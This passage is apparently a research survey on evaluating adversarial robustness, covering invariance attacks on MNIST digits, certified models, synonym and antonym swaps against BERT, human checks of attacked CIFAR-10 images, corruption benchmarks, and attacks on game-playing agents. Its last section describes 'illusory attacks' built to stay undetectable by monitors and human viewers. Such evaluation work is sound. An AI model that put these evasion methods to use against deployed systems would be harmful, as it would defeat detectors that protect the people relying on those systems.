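Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned distance, which might avoid the dilemma, is as hard as solving the task itself. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, someone could store one labelled image of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest one. If the new image shows a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is nearer than the other nine stored images, so this classifier would never make a mistake.

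Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. But computing this distance requires the correct labels that the evaluator hoped to do without.

Perfect alignment is a very demanding standard. In the number example, 2 is one step from 3, which has a different answer, but seven steps from −5, which has the same answer. Any distance that grows gradually will fail this way for inputs near a boundary between answers.

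An evaluator needs only a distance and a budget for which no correct answer changes within the budget around the test inputs. Every change in the model's output there is then a real error, even if the distance is misaligned elsewhere. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) builds a distance around this weaker requirement, using the directions in which an input's label would change. The ideal version of this distance is scaled so that no correct label changes within a distance of 1, but it still requires knowing where the correct labels change.

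An evaluator can sometimes know that two inputs have the same answer without knowing the answer. For example, an evaluator can see that renaming the variables in a Putnam problem leaves the solution unchanged without solving the problem. The lemma doesn't rule out such partial knowledge. But a list of safe changes is never a full distance, because it omits the harmless changes that nobody thought to list.

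### Turning one digit into another

To find out whether the dilemma affects real models, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to MNIST digits that gave them a new correct answer. For L0, which counts changed pixels, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20°, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and shear and resize them. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3.
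3. Group the differing pixels into clusters, and copy various combinations of clusters onto the 8.
4. Use an image generator to score how much each result looks like a real digit, and keep the best.

Copying only some of the clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. For L∞, the researchers blended the original towards a matched image of another digit as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

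Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an answer as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new label. These are the shares of images whose answer changed:

| Budget | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so ordinary disagreement can't explain these results. The difference between 37% and 88% also shows that an automatic search can badly underestimate how many answers can change within the budget.

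Next, the researchers ran several models on the automatic images whose answers had changed. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with the new human label:

| Changed images | Undefended | Binary-ABS | Trained on L∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 51% | 8% | 16% |

Binary-ABS rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. The rounding makes it robust to L∞ changes, because a black pixel raised to 0.4 still rounds to black. But an attacker can draw a new stroke at a brightness of 0.4, which people can see but the rounding erases. By the usual measure, Binary-ABS had 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4.

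The undefended model also did badly on the L∞ images, so robust training is not the only source of over-invariance. The row for 0.3 is based on only about 20 images, and the adversarially trained model was not designed to withstand L0 changes or a budget of 0.4. Still, every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended model did on all three sets of images.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with their own network and the handmade images. Adversarial training raised accuracy under L∞ attacks of 0.3 from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered agreement with people on the handmade images from 80.0% to 57.9%.

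### A valid proof of the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified model. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, the model would label the original digit correctly and keep giving it that label under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4.

On the 100 automatic images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, much as expected from the proof. But it agreed with the people who labelled the altered images only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on the 50 handmade images, 12% of the time. People had changed their answer on 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that always repeated the original label would also agree with them 63% and 12% of the time.

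The proof is correct, but like the edit-distance certificates, it covers only the model's output f(x′), not the correct answer O(x′). Readers who take the 87% as the share of digits on which the model is always right are assuming that people's answers don't change either.

When that assumption fails, the certificate guarantees an error. If the 50 handmade images are typical, and certified digits are as easy to alter as others, about 77% of test digits (0.87 × 0.88) have both a certificate and a nearby image that the model must get wrong.

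Such a model can still score well on ordinary test digits, partly because MNIST leaves wide gaps between its classes. The closest images of different digits that Goodfellow found were 0.76 apart in L∞, so a model can keep its output the same within nearly 0.38 of each without contradicting either label. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so even an endless supply of them might not include the altered images that lie in these gaps.

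The other reason is that a model can rely on what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features, such as the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this count helps to identify an 8, which uses a lot of ink, and a perturbation of 0.4 hardly changes the count because most pixels are close to black or white. But having many bright pixels doesn't make a digit an 8, since a 1 written with a thick pen can also have many.

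The researchers also give a mathematical example, simplified here. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the correct answer. A second feature, x₂, equals +1 or −1. In general it is almost unrelated to the correct answer, but in the cleaned-up dataset its sign matches the answer 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₂ is 99% accurate on the dataset, and no L∞ change of up to 0.99 can alter its output. But a change of slightly more than ½ can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the correct answer. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can therefore make this classifier wrong about every input, even though its robust accuracy is 99% by the usual measure.

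Showing a model more varied data should make such features less useful. Tramèr and colleagues trained models on digits that were rotated and shifted as well as perturbed. These models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

### Large budgets and simple images

MNIST is unusually simple, and 0.4 is an unusually large budget. At the customary 0.3, even editing by hand changed only 26% of the answers. The experiments therefore don't show that a budget of 8/255 on photographs changes any answers.

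Tramèr and colleagues reply that they chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset for which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They expect other tasks to show the same trade-off once models become robust enough. For photographs, they note that a small L2 change can hide any small object. They also cite a perturbation of 16/255 that made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and the CIFAR-10 images that Sharif and colleagues used to mislead people.

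They also reply that small training budgets already do some harm. MNIST models trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended model did. Over-invariance also extended beyond the training budget in a way that ordinary robustness did not. A model trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. In contrast, a model trained at 0.2 was more over-invariant than an undefended model on images altered by 0.3 or more. The logical argument predicts over-invariance only within the budget, so this finding needs its own confirmation on other datasets.

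Later work has shown that moderate changes to photographs can change how people classify them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, people saw photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories of animal. The researchers used a network trained with an L2 budget of 3 to design perturbations of up to 30. About 90% of people's answers for the perturbed photographs differed from the original category. When the perturbations were designed to produce a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. For many photographs, then, ε*(x) is below 30, at least for people who see them briefly. A distance of 30 is still ten times the customary ImageNet budget.

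Theory also gives a reason to expect ε* to be fairly small. Dai and Gifford (2021) show in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* that, however images of n by n pixels are sorted into classes, nearly every image in all but one class has a class-changing perturbation whose L2 size grows no faster than √n. The largest possible L2 distance grows in proportion to n, so these perturbations are relatively small for large images. The result should also apply to a person sorting images, but the new class might be "unrecognisable", and ε*(x) doesn't count such changes.

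The newest human test of robust ImageNet classifiers measured how often the models agree with people, but did not test the trade-off itself. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with about 86% for the majority choice of other people.

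The models' average was close to 50% by design, because the two models always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each human choice. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore still classify some images differently from people. But the pictures were not small perturbations of anything, and the comparison doesn't show whether robust training increased or reduced agreement.

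### A missing guarantee and a certain error

If the budget reaches ε*(x) and the model gives the same output for every input within it, the model is certainly wrong about at least one of those inputs. If the budget is below ε*(x), an error is possible but not certain, because the model has no guarantee outside the budget but may still handle the harmless changes there correctly.

The evidence is mixed on whether robust models resist kinds of change they were not trained on. L∞ training gave Engstrom and colleagues' models little protection against rotations, but Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training helped against several kinds of change it had not included.

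An imperfect distance can also be useful. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) accept that a perfectly aligned distance is unattainable and try to train CIFAR-10 models for an L∞ budget of 16/255. They believe that some perturbations within this budget change the answer and others don't. They use LPIPS, the learned image distance, to find perturbations that probably keep the answer, and train the model to keep its output on those. For perturbations that might change the answer, they let the output move partway towards a new class.

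At 16/255, their largest model had 35.3% robust accuracy, compared with 30.9% for the best earlier method. At 8/255, the figures were 58.0% and 56.2%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85%, but fell to 83.5% without LPIPS. Nobody labelled the perturbed images, so the scores at 16/255 depend on the assumption that the test attacks left the correct answers unchanged.

Addepalli and colleagues also noticed, from looking at examples, that the correct answer seems to change at smaller budgets for low-contrast images than for high-contrast ones. If ε*(x) varies so much between images, a single budget for a whole dataset will be too large for some and needlessly small for others.

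### Synonyms and antonyms

Language models can make the same two errors. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested over-sensitivity by replacing words with supposed synonyms and counting the cases in which the model changed its output. It tested over-invariance by replacing one word with its antonym and counting the cases in which the output stayed the same, which is an error here, as it is with contrast sets.

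These are the results for BERT on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A lower attack success rate is better:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER randomly swaps words for supposed synonyms during training and keeps the original label. It greatly reduced errors on synonyms but increased errors on antonyms, which fits the argument. A2T, a form of adversarial training, reduced errors on synonyms without increasing errors on antonyms. For BERT on Quora question pairs, it even lowered the antonym attack's success rate from 44.9% to 36.3%. The trade-off therefore depends on the training method, and perhaps on how far the training goes.

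Part of SAFER's result may come from its synonym list. Chen and colleagues describe the list as each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, which often places opposites close together. If SAFER used those vectors without correcting them for antonyms, its training would have directly taught the model to ignore some reversals of meaning.

Balanced adversarial training, their own method, uses both kinds of swap. Let x_s be the sentence with synonyms, x_a the sentence with an antonym, and d the distance between the vectors that the model computes for two sentences. Alongside the usual training objective, one version of the method adds this penalty:

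> max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

The penalty falls to zero once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. The method is meant to correct the misalignment inside the model. It produced fewer errors of both kinds than ordinary training, but more than twice as many errors on synonyms as SAFER.

Some answers counted as errors on antonym swaps may be correct. If "great" becomes "bad" in "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun", it still follows that the speaker recommends going out. Chen and colleagues chose tasks in which an antonym usually changes the correct answer, but not every swap does. When they added or removed "not" instead of swapping antonyms, they found a trade-off for the Quora questions but no significant one for MNLI.

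### When the correct answer is computable

If the trade-off comes from scoring models on altered images against the original labels, it should shrink when the training data includes the new labels. Rauter and colleagues added 500 altered digits, labelled by ten people, to ordinary adversarial training. The resulting model had 79.0% accuracy under L∞ attack and agreed with people on 71.0% of the handmade images. Adversarial training alone gave 88.9% and 57.9%, so adding the digits improved agreement with people but reduced ordinary robustness.

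In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used artificial networks so that they didn't need human judges. A program generated points of two classes, gave each point features, and linked points of the same class more often than points of different classes. Because the researchers knew the program's rules, they could calculate the more likely class of any point after any change to its links, and they treated that class as the correct answer.

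The usual budget for graph data is a number of added or removed links. In one setting, adding a single link to a node of the other class changed the correct answer for 11.2% of the nodes, and adding three changed it for 53.8%. The researchers then measured how many changes each model withstood and how much of that robustness was unwanted because the correct answer had already changed. The unwanted share was 30.3% for a common type of graph network. Under a stronger attack it was 11.4%, because the attack usually found a genuine error before the correct answer changed.

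They also prove that, for a newly added point, the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if the evaluator measures both over-sensitivity and over-invariance against the correct answers. The classifier that always picks the more likely class then has the best possible accuracy and makes neither error. The proof assumes that training can produce this classifier, which may not be true for a given type of network.

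When Gosch and colleagues counted only genuine errors, by using the recalculated answers instead of the old ones, the models' ranking stayed the same under strong attacks but could change significantly under weak ones.

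## Image robustness scores after people check the images

Gosch and colleagues could tell genuine errors from invalid examples because they had written the program that generated their data. With photographs, a person has to check the images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that set a new record by the standards of the RobustBench leaderboard, then examined every image it failed on.

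The classifier correctly labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 unaltered test images. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the leaderboard uses, was 73.71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, above the previous record of 71.07%. It failed on 2,629 images, including 632 that it had misclassified before the attack.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people marked each of their answers as low or high confidence. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the perturbation had added features of another animal or object. In the rest, people could not clearly make out any object.

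The MNIST experiments didn't show whether 8/255 is small enough to preserve the correct answers for photographs. These results suggest that it is too large when the attack targets a very robust model. They may not apply to less robust models, since *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* found this effect only with robust networks.

### What to do with an invalid image

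An evaluator can treat the 727 images in several ways:

| Treatment | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Leave them out | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count them as successes | 8,098 / 10,000 | 80.98% |

The leaderboard counts these 727 perturbed images as failures, and Bartoldson and colleagues left them out. But a better search might find valid perturbations of the same photographs that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy would return to 73.71% if the search found one for every photograph. If it found none, nearly all the photographs would count as correct, and robust accuracy could be as high as 80.98%.

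Invalid images also complicate comparisons between models. The new record beats the old one by only 264 images, far fewer than the 727 invalid images. The older model would overtake the newer one if at least 1,060 of its 2,893 failures (37%) were invalid, compared with 28% of the newer model's. However, the older model is more likely to have a smaller share of invalid failures than the newer one, because attacks on less robust models tend to fool people less. If its share were 20%, its corrected score would be 75.4%, and the gap between the models would widen from 2.6 to 4.1 points.

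Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Using the remaining 9,273 images for every model would favour the model they started with, because it had failed on all 727 images removed. Suppose another model also scores 73.71% on the full benchmark but withstands the attack on 200 of those 727 images. Removing them would discard 200 of its successes, so its score would rise to 77.3%, while the first model's would rise to 79.49%. A fair comparison needs a separate human check for each model.

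### Which way the correction errs

The validity rule is lenient towards ambiguous images. If an image looks equally like a cat and a dog, and all four raters guess between the two, the chance that at least two pick the original label is 11/16, or 69%. Most such images would pass as valid and still count against the model, which makes the corrected score too low. Including GPT-4 or adding more people under the same rule can only push the score in the same direction, since an extra rater can make an image valid but never invalid.

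Mistakes by the raters have the opposite effect. Removing an image that a careful observer could still name hides a real model error and makes the score too high. People correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images, 25% below their average on the unaltered versions. They must therefore have missed more than a tenth of the images even without an attack, and some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise from the start.

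All three people belonged to the research team, which could have affected their judgments in either direction. They knew the ten CIFAR-10 classes well, which should have helped them find the original object. But they also knew that the images had fooled a model, and might have given up on some too soon.

Nobody checked the 7,371 photographs on which the model succeeded, so any over-invariance there still counts as success. If perturbations within the budget could change the correct answer for 300 of these photographs, leaving those 300 out would lower the corrected score from 79.49% to 78.8%, and counting them as errors would lower it to 76.3%. AutoAttack searched for images that change the model's output and found none for these photographs. To find over-invariance, an evaluator would have to search for images that change people's answers, as Tramèr and colleagues did with MNIST.

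### The predicted ceiling

If people would correctly label every attacked image that the model got right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues compare this with a forecast of how far adversarial training can go. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data and fitted a formula to the results:

> loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

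Here N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training images, and the loss measures the model's error on ordinary and attacked images together. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. For training images of perfect quality, the fitted value of E was 0.48. The researchers converted loss to accuracy using the linear equation accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which gives a maximum accuracy of 89.8% at a loss of 0.48.

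The researchers suggest that models and people both stop near 90% because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. The match is suggestive, but a second formula they fitted to the experiments gave an E of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 86.8%. Both forecasts also extend well beyond the accuracies anyone had measured.

The human figure also depends on the model under attack. It adds the images that the model got right to those that the model got wrong but people got right, so attacking another model would give a different figure for the same people. Scaling up is unlikely to bring models to the human level. The researchers estimate that training a model to that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

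### Harmless changes that the budget leaves out

Invalid images understate a model's robustness, while a small budget can overstate it by excluding changes that would fool the model but not a person. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built 19 attacks outside the usual pixel norms to test models on such changes. One overlays rings like wood grain, another adds snowflakes, and a third, Kaleidoscope, scatters coloured polygons over the picture. Each attack searches within a limit for the most harmful settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

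Their main score is a model's average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. Defenders may not train on any of the eight. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

| Model | Unaltered | L∞, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% | 30.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
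| ResNet-50, trained on L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| DINOv2, ordinary training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 46.2% | 14.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 4.0% |

The first and last models are 58 points apart under the L∞ attack but 3 points apart on the average of the eight attacks. DINOv2 ranks fourth under L∞ and first on the average. (Another table in the paper gives its L∞ accuracy as 27.7%, apparently confusing it with its average on the eight attacks.) DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-large also differ from the other models in size and training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

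The two ResNet-50 models are a fairer comparison, and their ranking also reverses. The model trained on L∞ had the better L∞ score, but the one trained on L2 had the better average on the eight attacks. Both kinds of training still raised the average, since a ResNet-50 without adversarial training averaged only 1.6%.

Training with a larger L∞ budget can even reduce robustness to other changes. In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), a model's score for each attack is its accuracy divided by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieves, times 100. When the L∞ training budget rose from 4 to 16 steps of pixel value, the model's L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but its average score over six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

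The drop in ordinary accuracy from 83.9% to 74.5% may explain some of the fall. But a model trained on L2 perturbations had a similar ordinary accuracy, 76.8%, and averaged 50.7 on the same six attacks.

When scores are averaged over attacks, the ranking may depend on the strength chosen for each attack, because snow and polygons, like rotations and hue shifts, have no common unit. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that the medium strengths left the images' content intact. Averaging is also less strict than the test that Laidlaw and colleagues used, in which a model had to withstand every attack on the same image.

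### Overlays that people see through

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on photographs covered with a conspicuous grid of semi-transparent coloured hexagons. The grid's opacity went up to 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that maximum, the overlay can move a pixel value by half its full range, which is 32 times the L∞ budget of 4/255.

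Six people sorted 25 photographs at each opacity into ten classes, with no time limit. The models chose from the same ten classes on a larger set of photographs:

| | No overlay | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on similar overlays | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
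| ViT-B-16 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| CLIP-ViT-B-16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

Zimmerli and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that people were more robust than the models at every opacity. Three models did better than people at an opacity of 64, and one still did at 96. People had a clear lead only at 128, where their score comes from 150 answers, ten of them wrong.

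In the human check, people also chose among only ten very different classes. The researchers used the same overlay to test 36 models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its attack success rate against DINOv2-B was 60.2% at an opacity of 128. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds or bird species, and the hexagons may hide the details that distinguish them. A person who can still see a dog might not be able to name the breed, so some of the models' errors may be invalid.

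None of the models in the table was adversarially trained within a pixel budget. The experiment therefore shows that large changes to an image can leave the correct answer the same, but not that models with high RobustBench scores are vulnerable to such changes.

### Grading corruption by what people can see

Cameras produce noise, blur and glare even when no one is attacking the model. ImageNet-C, a widely used test of such corruptions, applies each one at five preset strengths. The same strength can affect photographs very differently. For example, brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph but easier to see in a dark one.

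*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) replaces preset corruption strengths with a range that people tolerate. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars under eight kinds of corruption. The researchers used their answers to estimate how much visible change people can withstand, and required a model to do equally well throughout that range. For frost, one requirement extends to a visible change of 0.91, on a scale where 0 is the original image and 1 means no visual information remains.

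In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) use this scale to score models. They calculate the change with VIF (visual information fidelity), a formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives:

> Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

They corrupt photographs at random strengths, calculate Δ for each one, and fit a smooth curve of accuracy against Δ. A model's score is the area under the curve from 0 to 1, so every degree of visible change has equal weight.

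They divided this range into 40 equal intervals and measured ImageNet-C's coverage as the share of intervals containing at least 20 of its images. Coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur to 59% for brightness. For Gaussian noise it was 44%, with almost no images below 0.5, so the benchmark's noise score gives little information about robustness to mild noise.

Such a gap can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model is 90% accurate on mild noise and 40% on heavy noise, while another is 80% and 45% accurate. The second model scores higher on a test with only heavy noise, but the first has the higher average over both, 65% to 62.5%. Shen and colleagues found such a reversal between two versions of a classifier called SIN. One was more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, and the other had the higher score over the full range.

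Giving every degree of change equal weight is also a choice, and it doesn't match how most cameras behave, since they don't produce mild and extreme noise equally often. Shen and colleagues suggest other weights for particular uses, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic. Like pixel norms, VIF doesn't measure rotations and shifts well, so Shen and colleagues restrict the method to changes that don't move anything in the image.

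For comparison with the models, 7,718 people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. For every corruption, people's accuracy fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The accuracy curves for the four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were those for five kinds of blur. But the drop came at different values of Δ for dissimilar corruptions, so the same Δ does not mean the same difficulty for people. An evaluator comparing noise with frost still needs the human accuracy curves.

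No model matched human accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise, although the best three did better than people above a Δ of 0.85. Whether this is an advantage depends on what determines the correct answer. If the task is to detect a real car through a noisy camera, a model that detects it is right even when people can't see it. If the correct answer is whatever people see in the noisy image, an image they can't recognize may not have one.

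### Pictures chosen because models disagree

Reznik and colleagues made their pictures by giving two robust classifiers different target classes and searching the image generator's inputs for a picture that each classifier would confidently assign to its own target. They ran the search at least eight times for every combination of models and classes and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

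The four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time. Unclear pictures don't explain this, because the classifiers matched people 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even when all ten people who judged a picture agreed.

How the researchers chose the pictures explains much of this result. Two classifiers that each disagreed with people on one picture in a million would still average 50% if the search found those pictures. The result therefore doesn't measure how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary photographs. It also doesn't contradict the models' robust accuracy, which covers only images within 4/255 of a test photograph.

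The selection of images did not determine how often each classifier in a pair would agree with people. A classifier that drew its boundaries between classes where people do could have matched them about 86% of the time, with the other matching them the rest of the time. But the split was never more uneven than 58% to 42%, so none of the four classifiers came close to human judgment on these images.

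Much of the failure was specific to the model under attack. Each of the four models agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of the pictures built against the other three. The average for the 17 robust models not used to make the pictures falls in the same range. These comparisons are fairer, but they still include only pictures on which at least two robust models disagreed, which are presumably harder than most.

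Among those 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people. With so few models, all from the top of the leaderboard, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

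## Agents: perturbed observations and reworded tasks

Unlike an image classifier, which answers once per picture, an agent takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what it faces next. If a perturbation makes a program playing a video game press the wrong button, the program may lose the game, or it may recover a moment later with no harm done.

Errors and perturbations both accumulate over a long task. If perturbations give an agent a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing 50 steps without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An attacker allowed to change each observation by an L2 distance of 0.2 can make a total L2 change of 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8, over 200 steps.

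A correct answer is also harder to define for an agent, because several actions are usually acceptable. A household robot can fetch a book before or after clearing the table, and an evaluator who required the original sequence of actions would count harmless differences as errors. The natural standard is whether the same outcomes remain acceptable. A rewording of "put a book on the side table" is answer-preserving if the same final arrangements of the room satisfy both requests. In a game or a simulated house, software can often check the outcome.

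This standard needs care when an attacker changes what the agent sees but not the world itself. A car approaching a pedestrian has to brake whatever its camera shows, so in one sense every perturbation of the image is answer-preserving, however large. But if the attacker replaces the image with one of an empty road, no driver who had only that image would brake, and the resulting crash doesn't show that the agent misread its input. An evaluator who wants to test the agent rather than the security of its camera also has to check whether the altered observation still contains enough information to act well.

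### Game screens tilted by a few pixels

Researchers borrowed perturbation budgets from image classification to test control policies, the rules by which an agent turns observations into actions. These budgets usually limit the Lp norm of the change to each screen separately. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared two kinds of attack on policies that play Atari games and measured the changes with LPIPS, the learned image distance.

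One attack searched for the smallest change, by a pixel norm, that would alter the policy's preferred action. The other attacks used no knowledge of the policy. They changed brightness and contrast, blurred the screen, added compression artefacts, rotated the screen by up to 5°, shifted it by a pixel or two, or tilted its perspective so that no corner moved more than three pixels. Korkmaz measured the damage as a share of the score that the policy could lose:

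> impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − minimum score for the game)

These are the results for the norm-based attack and the perspective tilt:

| Game | Norm-based attack: impact | LPIPS | Tilt: impact | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 0.066 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.262 | 0.87 | 0.012 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.613 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.271 | 0.97 | 0.042 |
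| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.134 | 0.62 | 0.044 |

The tilt did about as much damage as the norm-based attack, or more, in every game, at a smaller LPIPS distance. The other changes followed this pattern less consistently. Blur, for example, had a larger LPIPS distance than the norm-based attack in BankHeist and TimePilot.

The largest gap in the table, in Pong, may reflect how LPIPS works more than what players would notice. Pong's screen is mostly plain background, and LPIPS scales each list of activations to length one, so faint noise on a plain area may add a lot to the distance. Korkmaz calls the simple changes imperceptible based on these distances and example screens, without a study of viewers. The simple attacks also involved some tuning, since their settings differed from game to game.

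Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training within a norm budget, but the evidence is mixed. At the settings in the table, most of the simple changes ruined ordinary and adversarially trained policies alike, so those results don't show which training method is more robust. The clearest exception favours adversarial training. In BankHeist, blur caused 0.3% of the possible loss for one adversarially trained policy and 98% for the ordinary policy. Tests that varied the strength of each change support the conclusion better. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value made the adversarially trained policies collapse and hardly affected the ordinary one.

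### Detectability over a whole episode

Limiting the size of the perturbation at each step doesn't ensure that the observations are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent is balancing a pole on a cart, and an attacker shifts the reported angle left at one step and right at the next. Both changes are small, but together they make the pole appear to move in a way that no physical force could produce.

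Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore measure an attack by how easily someone could detect it from complete episodes. Let τ be the record of everything the agent sees and does in one episode. P(τ) is the probability of that record without an attack, and Q(τ) its probability under attack. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

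> KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) ln( P(τ) / Q(τ) )

The attacker tries to reduce the agent's reward while keeping this divergence at or below ε. If the divergence is zero, attacked and normal episodes have the same distribution, so no detector can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a perfect illusory attack.

They illustrate it with a one-step task with two starting states, A with probability ⅓ and B with probability ⅔. The agent sees the state and picks an action to suit it. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's average reward from 1 to 0. But the agent now sees A two-thirds of the time, and anyone who watches enough episodes will notice the change. The divergence is ⅓ ln 2, or about 0.23.

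A perfect illusory attack shows B whenever the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, exactly as it would without an attack. Its average reward is 1/6, so the attacker does slightly less damage than it could in exchange for being undetectable. Being undetectable does not limit the size of each change, so the attacker may swap one state for a completely different one.

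For any ε above zero, observing more episodes helps the defender because the divergence adds up over independent episodes. An attack with a divergence of 0.01 per episode reaches a total of 1 after 100 episodes.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks on four simulated control tasks in which the agent observes at most 17 numbers, such as angles and speeds. They gave the illusory attacks the same L2 budget per step as two earlier attacks, and added a detector tuned to a 3% false alarm rate. The detector caught the earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. The earlier attacks did more damage when detection was ignored, but when the researchers counted detected attacks as harmless, the earlier attacks scored close to zero and the illusory ones scored highest.

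Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether each system was the same as one they had seen working normally. They usually spotted the earlier attacks, but they flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes. The difference between those last two rates was not statistically significant, but a sample of ten people is only weak evidence that there was no difference.

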